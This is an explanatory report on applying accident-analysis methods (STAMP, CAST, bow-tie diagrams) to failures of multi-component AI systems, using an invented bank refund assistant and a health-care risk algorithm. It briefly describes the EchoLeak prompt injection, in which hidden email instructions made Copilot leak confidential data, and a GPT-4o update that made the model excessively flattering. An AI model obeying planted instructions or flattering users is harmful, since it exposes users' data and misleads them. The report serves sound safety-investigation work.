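# Systems-theoretic accident analysis of failures in AI systems with many components

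## Background: accident models and AI systems with many components

Systems-theoretic accident analysis treats safety as a matter of controlling a whole system, both to explain accidents and to look for possible ones in advance. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the model behind it, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in 2004. Two methods are based on STAMP. Investigators use CAST after an accident, and designers use STPA to look for hazards before one. STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and car-making, and researchers have more recently begun to try it on AI.

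Systems-theoretic accident models are attractive for AI because a customer or benefits claimant nearly always deals with a multi-component AI system, even when people talk about "the model" getting something wrong. Such a system consists of one or more models together with the data, software, tools, people and organisations that make them work as a service. It can do harm even when no single part is broken. In that case, an investigator who looks for a broken part will find nothing or blame a part that was working.

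Which of these happens depends a good deal on the investigator's accident model, their idea of how accidents come about. Many investigators hold one without giving it much thought. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) warns that the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure of an analysis and, through it, the results.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

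From here on, this report uses one example, an assistant that a fictional European bank runs to handle requests for fee refunds.

A customer writes in the bank's app that a fee was wrong and asks for the money back. Software searches a store of policy documents and passes the best-matching passages, along with the customer's message and account record, to a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies). The language model drafts an answer and proposes a refund if the passages seem to allow it. A second model compares the draft with the same passages and blocks it if the two disagree. If the draft gets through, a payment tool sends refunds of up to €200. Larger refunds go to staff, who also handle complaints and maintain the policy store under the direction of managers. Every night a reconciliation program compares the payments that left the bank with the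 refunds on customers' accounts and reports any mismatch. The company that supplies the language model and a financial regulator are outside the bank.

Suppose that the bank has always refunded the fee on foreign-currency card payments to anyone who asked, and that on 1 March it stops. Staff add the new policy to the store but keep the old one, because the bank still has to answer complaints about charges from February. The search keeps returning the old passage because its wording is closer to the way customers write. The language model drafts a reply that follows the passage accurately, and the second model confirms that the two agree. The payment tool sends €12 for each refund, far below its limit, and the reconciliation program finds a matching entry for every payment. Every component has worked as designed, but after six weeks the bank has made 9,000 refunds that it did not owe, about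 €108,000 in total.

### Chains, trees and Swiss cheese

The simplest accident model is a chain of events, in which each event leads to the next until someone is hurt. Its best-known form is Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s, a row of five dominoes: a person's social environment and ancestry, the person's faults, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Anyone who explains an accident this way assumes that the row has a first domino and that a safety engineer can remove any domino without changing the others.

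Fault trees are a more careful relative. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised them in 1962 for a study of the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes down one undesired event and works backwards, joining causes through logic gates. Below an OR gate any one of the causes is enough. Below an AND gate all of them have to occur together. With probabilities attached, the tree gives a number:

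- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), provided that A and B are independent

Assuming that failures are independent can greatly understate the risk. If the refund assistant's language model proposes a wrong refund in 1 claim out of 100, and the second model misses 1 wrong draft in 50, multiplying the rates implies that a wrong refund gets past both in 1 claim out of 5,000. This is valid only if the second model's misses are unrelated to whatever misled the first. In March, both models worked from the same outdated passage. The second model would miss almost every error of that kind, so the true rate for such errors would be much closer to 1 in 100. An analyst can include a shared cause in a fault tree as one event that appears in several branches, but the calculation then becomes much harder, and not all software can do it.

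A fault tree can have many first causes, whereas a chain of events has one. Each branch ends in a "basic event", usually a component failure, which the analyst does not trace any further. An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It must start from a single initiating event, such as a power cut, and it splits at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works, until every path reaches an outcome. An analyst who multiplies fixed probabilities along a path, without considering how one outcome changes the probability of the next, assumes that the events are independent.

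James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in the slices as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they all happen to line up. Reason widened the search for causes beyond the "active failures" of front-line workers to include "latent" ones, such as a bad purchasing decision, which can lie dormant for months. His model therefore doesn't need a single first cause. It does assume that the holes are independent, since holes that open at random and line up by chance have no common origin.

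Safety researchers disagree about how much this matters. The 2025 review classifies the Swiss cheese model, like the domino model, as a chain-of-event model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's development over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, the paper concludes that the model is still relevant, partly because its foundations are systemic. Both readings seem defensible. The model includes managers and designers through latent failures, but its image of cheese slices cannot represent a single decision that opens a hole in every slice on the same morning, which is roughly what happened at the bank on 1 March.

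### Why Leveson left the event chain

Leveson makes the fullest case against chain-of-events accident models in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She grants that they work well for failures of physical parts and for fairly simple systems, but objects to extending them beyond these cases.

The first event in a chain of events is arbitrary. An investigator can always add an earlier one, so the "root cause" is wherever the investigator stopped. If the purpose is to assign blame, the search tends to stop at the first person who can plausibly be blamed. The links between events are also open to choice. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia. Two of the events are undisputed. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and he then typed R into the flight computer, where it stood for a different beacon,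 near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that could link the two events, including that the pilot did not verify the new course, that the chart labelled Rozo "R" when the computer did not, that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers, and that there was no worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each explains the sequence completely, so the choice between them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

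Event-chain models also leave little room for slow change. For years before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the plant's owners cut costs by doing without refrigeration, putting off maintenance and reducing the workforce. None of these was a decision to run a dangerous plant. On the night of the leak, a worker washing pipes left out a metal disk. Leveson argues that, with the plant in that state, something else would have set off an accident even if the disk had been in place. She draws on Jens Rasmussen, who held that organisations under competitive pressure drift towards the edge of safe operation. This directly challenges the idea that holes in the defences line up by chance. If cost pressure weakens all the defences together, an investigator could have foreseen that the holes would line up.

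Operators rarely follow written procedures exactly, and production can stop when they do so deliberately ("working to rule"). An investigator can therefore always find somebody who broke a rule before an accident, and Leveson finds it unsurprising that reports attribute 70 to 80 per cent of accidents to operator error.

The argument most relevant to AI is that accidents can happen even when no component fails. Leveson's example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did so. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low, the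 reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air. Every component, including the software, had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

Adding redundant components can even make things worse. During flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, all the software problems testers found came from the program that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

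Most of the reactor argument may carry over to a language model. However, an investigator could check the reactor computer's behaviour against a written rule, and nobody wrote a rule for how a language model chooses between passages. Saying that such a component "met its specification" may therefore mean little more than that it passed the bank's tests, which makes it harder to distinguish a part that failed from one that worked as intended.

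### STAMP: safety as control

In Leveson's alternative, a loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as injury, disclosed data or money paid out wrongly. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. The refund assistant is in a hazardous state as soon as it works from a policy no longer in force, even if no customer asks about that fee that day. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must maintain to stay out of a hazard. For the reactor, Leveson's constraint is that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must always open the water valve first. For the bank, the constraint might be that the assistant approves a refund only under the policy in force for that charge.

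In STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and broken parts are only one way control can be inadequate. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system. Leveson gives the example of a valve. An engineer can test how reliably it opens and closes, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing which plant it is in. Similarly, the payment tool's €200 limit guards well against one enormous mistake but does not prevent 9,000 small ones.

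The unit of analysis is the control loop, which has four elements:

- a controller, which may be a person or a program;
- a process model, the controller's picture of the state of the thing it controls;
- control actions, by which the controller changes that state;
- feedback, which keeps the process model up to date.

Accidents can happen when the process model differs from the real state. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and saw an indication that it had moved when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to the valve's power supply and not to its position. The bank's reconciliation has a similar flaw. Its reports show that each payment matches an entry on an account, but a manager could easily take a clean report as confirmation that the bank owed the money. The language model acts as a controller when it proposes a refund. Its process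 model includes a policy that is no longer in force, and it receives no feedback about whether earlier refunds were due.

Control loops form a hierarchy. The language model directs payments, staff direct the assistant, managers direct staff, and regulators set limits for the bank. Each level constrains the one below through rules, budgets or instructions, and should receive feedback about how well those constraints work. Analysts draw this hierarchy as a control structure, a diagram showing who or what directs each process, through which control actions, and with what feedback. Leveson draws one hierarchy for a system's development and another for its operation, because the manufacturer has to communicate its assumptions to the people who run the system, and they have to report their experience back. Standards can take years to change, so in a fast-moving field the lower levels may have to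 adapt the constraints they receive or add their own.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands shows what the upper levels add. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reconstructs it from the official report. Operators were restarting a reactor after a change of catalyst and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and produced gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Although the safety features worked as designed, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

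A chain of events would probably end with the operators, who had turned up the heat when it was already too high. Leveson asks what they knew. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and they had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. Operators without the necessary experience had written the work instructions, which no safety expert reviewed. The catalyst's composition had changed since tests showed it to be harmless, and nobody had repeated them. Dutch inspectors, short of resources, mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper. Leveson's reconstruction is limited because it relies on the official report, which leaves out some of the reasons behind the management decisions, so she can only surmise them.

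Leveson presents STAMP as an extension of the older models, and a fault tree is still a sensible way to analyze a broken server at a bank. But she no longer measures risk by the probability and severity of failures. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the constraints. This basis is more defensible when nobody knows the probabilities, but less convenient for a bank that wants a single figure for expected losses.

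Researchers have already applied STAMP to automated decisions in public services. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They traced control and feedback through technical, operational, organisational and institutional layers with the help of eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and the ombudsmen's offices. They found hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed by itself, including that citizens might be unable to contest a wrong decision. The study had only eight participants, and the tool applies rules that people wrote from the law, so the study is better evidence for using STAMP on the organisation around an algorithm than on a model that has learned from data.

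### Bow-ties, and the question of layers

Many organisations that will have to investigate AI failures already use another kind of diagram, the bow-tie. It centres on one top event, the moment when control is lost but no consequence has yet followed. For the refund assistant, this could be the approval of a refund that the current policy does not allow, before the money leaves the bank. Threats are on the left and consequences on the right. Along the paths between them, the analyst places barriers, which are safeguards that should stop a threat from causing the top event or the top event from causing a consequence. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) describes the diagram as a much simpler form of a fault tree joined to an event tree, which its authors and their colleagues have taught for some forty years. The diagram is quick to read and useful for starting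 a discussion. Its lines show the order of events and barriers from left to right, whereas the lines in a STAMP control structure show who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controller receives. In a simple bow-tie, the second model and the nightly reconciliation would appear as two barriers, and no line would show that the second model depends on the same policy store as the first.

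Both pictures encourage an analyst to sort causes into layers. A layer is a level at which the analyst groups causes or effects, and the useful layers for AI systems are the model, operations, data and regulation. This report calls the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model barriers, to keep them distinct from layers. Sorting is useful because it helps show who can fix a failure. If the cause lies in the data, the people who maintain the data can correct it without anyone retraining a model or involving the regulator.

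The 9,000 refunds are hard to assign to one layer. The cause could be the data, because an outdated document was in the store, or operations, because nobody was responsible for keeping old policies out of the search. It could also be the models, because neither took account of the passage's date, or the duty to answer old complaints, which was why the document was still in the store. As with the beacon at Cali, each answer explains the whole sequence, and each would send a different team to fix a different thing. But when a server overheats and takes the payment tool down for an hour, the cause does seem to lie in one layer. The two cases must differ in some way that an investigator can identify, ideally before repairs begin. When can the causes of an AI failure be separated by layer?

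## Investigating an AI failure with CAST, step by step

The bank's investigators need to know what happened and who, or what, could have prevented it before they can sensibly argue about which layer caused the 9,000 refunds. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a procedure for finding this out in five steps: assemble the facts, model the control structure, analyse each component's part in the loss, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and draw up improvements. Some versions have more steps. For example, MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015), a set of slides on cybersecurity, has separate steps for coordination between controllers and for change over time.

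In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, apply all five steps to an AI failure. Their case is a machine-learning model that an American health system used to choose patients for a care programme. Researchers made the failure public in 2019, and the system was simple enough to illustrate every step of the method.

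### Step 1: assemble the facts

The investigator first writes down the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety constraint that the system broke. The health system's "high-risk care management" programme gave extra care to patients with complex needs. Walsh and Schulker define the loss as death or injury. The hazard is that the system did not enrol high-risk patients, and the constraint is that it must enrol them.

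The system could not have kept this constraint. The programme was expensive and had few places, so some high-risk patients would have missed out however well the model worked. A more realistic constraint is that places go to the patients with the greatest medical need. The loss is also partly an inference, because the analysis reasons from a disparity among patients who got places to harm among those who did not.

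Investigators can start from losses and hazards identified in earlier incidents. Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, choosing only those in which an AI system had caused or nearly caused tangible harm. They found 7 losses and 14 hazards that recurred across the set. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, which came mainly from AI in vehicles and other moving machines. The usual hazard in those cases was a failure to keep a minimum distance. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits came mainly from systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the usual hazards were imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit. None of these losses or hazards is unique to AI, although Walsh and Schulker think the unsafe actions behind them, and the remedies,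 may be.

The counts are a poor guide to how often each kind of harm happens. The database depends heavily on news reports, and a car crash reaches the news much sooner than a skewed risk score does.

Next, the investigator puts the events in order. Because places were scarce, the health system needed a way to rank patients. Developers trained a model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, and used predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals then used the model to score their patients. The programme automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those between the 55th and 97th for evaluation, while patients below the 55th got neither.

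The model failed because it used the dollar value of future claims as a stand-in for medical need. In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and will generate $12,000 in claims next year, while the other has difficulty getting appointments and will generate $7,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the first patient well above the second, although they need the same care. In the real case, some groups used essential medical services less than their health required, so the model scored them too low and the programme withheld places from them.

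Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, measured the effect in a widely used commercial algorithm. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. They calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

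Investigators use a CAST timeline mainly to find questions to ask, and it can start long before the failure. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a blog post based on Leveson's CAST handbook, gives an example from ordinary software. A service stopped answering a customer's requests for almost two hours. The support team told the customer that the root cause was someone turning on a new feature when multi-threading (doing several tasks at once) was already on, and promised to make that combination impossible.

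The blogger's own timeline starts years earlier, when developers hurriedly built a component designed to do one task at a time. The blogger asks questions that the support team had skipped: why it was possible to turn on two incompatible settings, whether the engineers who changed the settings and the developers who wrote the software had different ideas of the risk, and why the service waited for a reply with no time limit. The post also records a constraint that held, which was that failed requests went through properly on a second try. Recording working controls is useful because an investigator who lists only what went wrong may recommend replacing one of them.

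### The records that an AI investigation needs

An investigator needs the right records to answer such questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes these records for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting on the world through tools such as a browser or a bank account. The refund assistant is a simple example. The paper groups the records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. It includes versions under documentation, but the table below gives them their own row because they are easy to forget.

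| Record | Contents | What the bank's investigators could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of every component, with times and identifiers: messages, instructions, retrieved passages, written reasoning, filter results | Which passage the search returned for each claim |
| System documentation and access | Design, training methods, safeguards, a log of changes, and a way to run the same system again | Why the second model compares drafts only with the retrieved passages |
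| Tool information | Each tool's permissions, instructions, actions and errors, and its state before and after use | Whether the payment tool checked anything besides the €200 limit |
| Versions and settings | The exact version of each model, program, prompt and document store, and the settings that control randomness | Whether the models changed on 1 March or only the documents did |

Suppose the bank had kept only customers' messages, the assistant's replies and the payments. Its investigators would see replies that confidently applied a policy no longer in force, and would probably conclude that the language model had invented it. They might then ask the supplier for a better model, but that model would also follow the old passage. Ezell and colleagues therefore want logs for every component, including the "scaffolding", the ordinary software that assembles the model's inputs and passes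 on its outputs.

Records also have to be kept long enough. Ezell and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The bank took six weeks to notice its refunds, so if it had relied on a supplier's 30-day logs, it would already have lost the first twelve days, including the day the policy changed. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent handles money or other matters in which incidents are more likely or more serious. Longer storage reduces customers' privacy, since the logs contain whatever they typed.

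Investigators need more than technical logs to explain a decision that people made in a meeting. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) therefore ask organisations to preserve design changes made after launch, descriptions of safeguards, registers of the risks that staff assumed, and the routes for approval and escalation. At the bank, such records would show who decided to leave the old policy in the store and whether anyone asked what the search would do with it. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that the "end" of an incident can mean the day someone repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. They recommend marking information as known, estimated or unknown.

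EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how a lack of such records limits an investigation. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices left out the logs and the design of the defences. Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had let both the malicious input and the harmful output through, but not whether the language model had failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request or had distinguished it and complied anyway. An engineer would probably treat those two faults differently, so without the records an outsider cannot judge whether Microsoft fixed the right one.

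Public incident databases also rarely contain logs or system details, so a review like Walsh and Schulker's can count losses and hazards with more confidence than it can explain them. The care programme is unusual because such details were available. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the dataset behind the 2019 study contained the algorithm's predictions, the data and objective that went into it, and detailed patient outcomes. The researchers could therefore compare the predictions with an independent measure of how ill patients were, which they could not have done with the scores alone.

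### Step 2: model the control structure

In the second step, the investigator draws the control structure. Walsh and Schulker's diagram has four controllers above the patients:

- Machine-learning engineers train the model, using historic claims.
- Administrators approve or refuse the use of the model.
- The model enrols or releases patients, using clinical data, and refers some of them to doctors.
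- Doctors also enrol or release patients, using clinical data.

The model is both a controller and a controlled process. It acts as a controller when it receives data about patients, estimates their state as a predicted cost, and changes who gets care. It is also a process that engineers and administrators are supposed to keep within limits. Anything in the middle of a hierarchy has both roles, such as a ward manager who directs nurses and takes direction from a hospital board.

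A trained model acquires its picture of the world differently from a ward manager. The engineers chose the data and the label (the quantity that the model learns to predict), and training produced the rule for ranking patients. Because they chose claims as the label, the model's picture of a patient was a picture of spending. Training is thus an indirect control action, and engineers have to measure its results because they cannot infer them from their own instructions.

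When the model is treated as a controller, the investigator asks what information it had, whether its process model was right and whether feedback ever corrected it. When it is treated as a controlled process, the investigator asks whether the people above it understood its behaviour, could change it and would have heard if it went wrong. The investigator needs both sets of questions, because someone who treats the model only as a controller will tend to stop at "the model was biased", and someone who treats it only as equipment may overlook that it was enrolling patients whom nobody else had reviewed.

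At the bank, the language model controls the payment tool. The supplier controls the language model through training, bank staff control it through its instructions and the policy store, and the second model controls it by blocking drafts. Each controller observes a different part of its behaviour. The supplier cannot know that a fee policy has changed, and staff may not know how the supplier's latest version chooses between two conflicting passages.

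An investigator also has to decide what the diagram includes. Walsh and Schulker drew the boundary around the healthcare system, which leaves out regulators. They also placed the engineers next to the hospital's administrators, as though they were colleagues. But the algorithm in the 2019 study was a commercial product, and the engineers of such a product may work for another company that sees only the data its contract allows. The diagram would then need to show a vendor, a customer, and the feedback that has to pass between them.

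### Step 3: analyse each component's part in the loss

For every controller, the investigator records its safety responsibility, its role in the loss and the reason for that role. Walsh and Schulker's findings were these:

| Component | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Ensure that medical resources go where they do most good | Approved the model although it predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | The model was a black box to them, and they had no feedback about how well it worked in use |
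| Engineers | Create a model that distributes those resources effectively | Chose the imperfect stand-in | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and had no feedback from use |
| Model | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | It predicted future claims and not future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | The model made assignments automatically, and the doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias |

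The entries under "role in the loss" pair an action with the circumstances that made it unsafe. Administrators approve models as a normal part of their job, and an approval is a problem only when the model predicts the wrong thing. STAMP analysts use the term "unsafe control action" for an action, or a failure to act, that is unsafe in its circumstances. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four kinds: a controller does not give a command needed for safety, gives an unsafe one, gives a command too early or too late, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. The administrators gave an unsafe approval, and the model and the doctors did not order an enrolment that was needed for safety.

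The "why" column is the hardest to fill in. Investigators who know how things ended are tempted to write that the engineers should have chosen a better label, which only describes the gap between what the engineers did and what someone now wishes they had done. Training slides from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, recommend finding out why an action made sense to the person at the time. They suggest looking at conflicting goals, unwritten rules, demands on attention, and whether information was observable or only available. Entropic Thoughts suggests checking a draft report for phrases such as "the operator must" or "the operator didn't", which usually mean that the writer is relying on evidence collected after the accident.

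By that standard, the engineers' choice is easy to understand. They had claims data to train on, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that cost looked like an effective stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. An engineer who tested the model against future claims would have seen good results. Testing it against illness would have revealed the problem, but the engineers had no better measure of medical need.

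The model's row differs from the others because it gives a mechanism rather than a person's reasons, which may include beliefs, pressures and habits that an investigator can ask about. The explanation for the mechanism is in the engineers' row. In the model's row, "responsibility" means only the job that people gave it, and does not imply that anyone could hold the model to account.

#### Filling in the row for an AI agent

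The mechanism of a failure is harder to find in a system that reads documents, uses tools and plans several steps ahead. Ezell and colleagues offer three groups of factors to check, including system factors and contextual factors. System factors come from an agent's development and stay the same between uses. They are the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to one use and include an unclear task, a tool that fails or has too many permissions, and information that is missing, outdated or malicious.

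Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In their example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to understand that subscribers pay repeatedly (understanding), choose to build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). They stress that these labels describe observable behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

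System factors can combine in ways the developer does not expect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the flattery. An investigator who tested each change separately could have found no problem with any of them.

The refund assistant's failure fits all three categories. The old policy in the store is a contextual factor (outdated information), the search that ignored dates is a system factor (scaffolding), and the language model's reliance on a misleading passage could count as an error of understanding. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts to use whichever category best points to a repair. They give the example of a faulty reward signal, which developers could correct by redesigning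 the reward or by stating the task more clearly. This advice is sensible for choosing a repair, but it makes an incident's category weak evidence about where the cause lay.

Their framework fits only partly into CAST. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, with the cognitive error closest to the harm, and it has no category for the manager who approved the agent or the regulator who never asked about it. In a CAST analysis, it works best as a checklist for the agent's row. An agent's written reasoning can suggest what went wrong, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its output. An investigator should test that reasoning against the rest of the log or, if the system is still available, by running the same request again with one thing changed.

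#### Why the doctors did not catch it

Organisations often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an automated decision or makes the final one, to catch the machine's mistakes. Doctors had this role in the care programme. Walsh and Schulker conclude that the risk remained despite their presence, because people may trust an algorithm too much and may share its bias.

The percentile rules also limited which of the model's mistakes the doctors could correct. A patient whom the model wrongly placed below the 55th percentile was not referred to them, so even a perfectly fair and sceptical doctor could not have corrected that mistake.

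Walsh and Schulker's finding comes from this one case, not from their review of 100 incidents. One case is enough to refute the claim that a human reviewer makes an automated decision safe, but it doesn't show how often reviewers fail or how much worse the programme would have been without them.

### Step 4: look for flaws in the structure as a whole

In the fourth step, the investigator looks at how the controllers were connected, because a table with one row for each controller can make the failure look like four separate mistakes. Walsh and Schulker found flaws in the original design, in feedback and in communication.

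The original design gave the model a lot of authority by letting it enroll patients without anyone's agreement. The health system could instead have used the model to recommend patients to doctors, give doctors the risk score, point out risk factors, or audit doctors' decisions. Walsh and Schulker add that these arrangements would work only if the doctors did not have the same bias as the model. The bank's second model had the same weakness.

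Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback about the model's decisions and its performance in use. Walsh and Schulker propose tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. An average for all enrolled patients could look reassuring, since it would show that the programme was treating sick people. To see the disparity, the health system would have to compare groups of patients with the same score, and to see its full extent, it would also have to look at the patients who were not enrolled.

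Automatic monitoring is unlikely to supply all the feedback a system needs. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. At the bank, customers who received refunds they were not owed had little reason to complain, so the bank would have needed to check a sample of refunds against the policy in force.

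The communication flaw was that nobody had arranged for the engineers to discuss the model with the administrators and doctors. The administrators and doctors did not know how the model arrived at its scores, and the engineers, who did, had a limited grasp of the medical and social setting. A doctor who learned that the score was actually a forecast of claims might well have objected that some patients claim little because they cannot get care.

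Walsh and Schulker's fourth step leaves out organisational culture and change over time, which can matter just as much. Leveson writes that cultural assessments at the Texas City oil refinery, the site of a fatal explosion in 2005, consistently found that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems. She also blames how managers had distributed responsibility and authority. At such a site, a "feedback" arrow on the diagram may represent reports that staff are afraid to write, so an investigator has to ask the people at both ends whether information actually passes between them.

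Change over time is central to the bank's case. The assistant became unsafe for this fee in March, although its control structure had not changed since February. Until 1 March, the store held only one policy on the fee, so it did not matter that nobody was responsible for keeping old policies out of the search. A diagram drawn for one date would show the missing responsibility but not why it became dangerous.

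### Step 5: draw up improvements

Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

1. Include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm, because engineers may be unaware of biases in a model or its data.
2. Choose a different label for the model to predict, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish the algorithm's decisions, with identities removed, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends across groups.
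4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between people and the model, for example by having the model make recommendations to doctors or audit their decisions.

Changing the label has the best evidence of the four remedies. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the 2019 researchers reduced the bias by 84 per cent when they stopped basing predictions only on future cost. A count of chronic conditions could still preserve some of the bias, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The health system would need the published decisions to find out how much bias remained, and someone with the authority to change the model would have to read them. A new division of work is the least certain remedy, because Walsh and Schulker found that the doctors shared the model's bias.

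The causes of a failure can be spread across a system's layers even when the most effective repair is in one of them. CAST found contributions from engineers, administrators, doctors and the model, along with unequal access to care, which none of them had created. Changing what the model predicted removed 84 per cent of the measured bias in its scores. That repair would not have addressed the doctors' own bias or the missing feedback, so an investigator who stopped at the label would have left both problems in place.

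## Building a bow-tie diagram for an AI failure

A full CAST analysis fills many pages, but the bank's managers may have only half an hour to decide which repairs to pay for. A bow-tie diagram shows them the safeguards between a cause and a loss in a single picture. An analyst can draw one before or after a failure. The five steps are naming the source of harm, choosing the top event, listing the threats and consequences, placing the barriers, and adding the conditions that weaken each barrier.

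Bow-tie diagrams have no standard notation, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* notes, so they differ in small ways. DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance from Australia's military aviation regulator, gives some of the most exact rules.

### Naming the source of harm

Bow-tie users begin with a hazard, by which they mean a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers of the most advanced AI argue that their systems are safe, gives this definition, which is the usual one in safety engineering. A tank of petrol is a hazard in this sense even if it is in perfect condition. STAMP analysts use the word for a state of the system, so they would call only a leaking tank a hazard.

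DASA tells analysts to describe the source of harm as an activity that the organisation wants and still has under control, and to indicate its scale. For the bank, this could be "the assistant pays fee refunds of up to €200 without asking staff". The bank's STAMP hazard, that the assistant works from a policy no longer in force, is closer to a bow-tie's top event, because by then the bank has already lost some control. A team that uses both methods can avoid confusion by writing "source of harm" on its bow-ties and keeping "hazard" for the STAMP meaning.

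### Choosing the top event

The top event decides which safeguards count as prevention and which as recovery, and a poor choice can leave a failure out of the diagram altogether. Three candidates for the refund assistant give quite different diagrams:

| Top event | Safeguards on the left | Safeguards on the right | What the diagram gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong answer | Training, instructions, upkeep of the policy store | Second model, spending limit, reconciliation | Includes harmless mistakes about opening hours, and omits payments that go wrong without the model |
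| The payment tool accepts a wrong instruction | Second model, spending limit | Reconciliation and recovery of the money | Omits refunds that the bank owed but refused |
| Customers lose money | Almost everything | Compensation | Omits the 9,000 refunds, from which customers gained |

The first candidate is too early. It could also lead to a dispute over wording, because the language model followed its passage accurately in March and someone could fairly claim that its answer was right.

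"Customers lose money" is too late to be the top event, because it is a consequence. DASA's example of a top event is an engine failure, which puts the aircraft in an unsafe state but still leaves the crew time to prevent an accident.

The top event is the moment when the payment tool accepts a wrong instruction. The bank has then lost control of the payment but can still get the money back, and investigators can find that moment in a log. This event covers wrong amounts, wrong accounts and outdated policies, whether the mistake began with the model, the search or a member of staff.

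This bow-tie does not cover valid claims that the assistant rejects, which need their own diagram. DASA expects one source of harm to produce several diagrams, and warns that merging them under a vague top event, such as "a refund goes wrong", will result in a confusing picture.

### Listing threats and consequences

A threat must lead directly to the top event and, under DASA's rules, must be able to do so without any other threat. A failed barrier is not a threat. If the second model misses an error in the draft, for example, the threat is whatever put the error there, because the second model cannot send a payment. The threat may have existed for a long time, like a programming fault that has no effect until the right circumstances arise.

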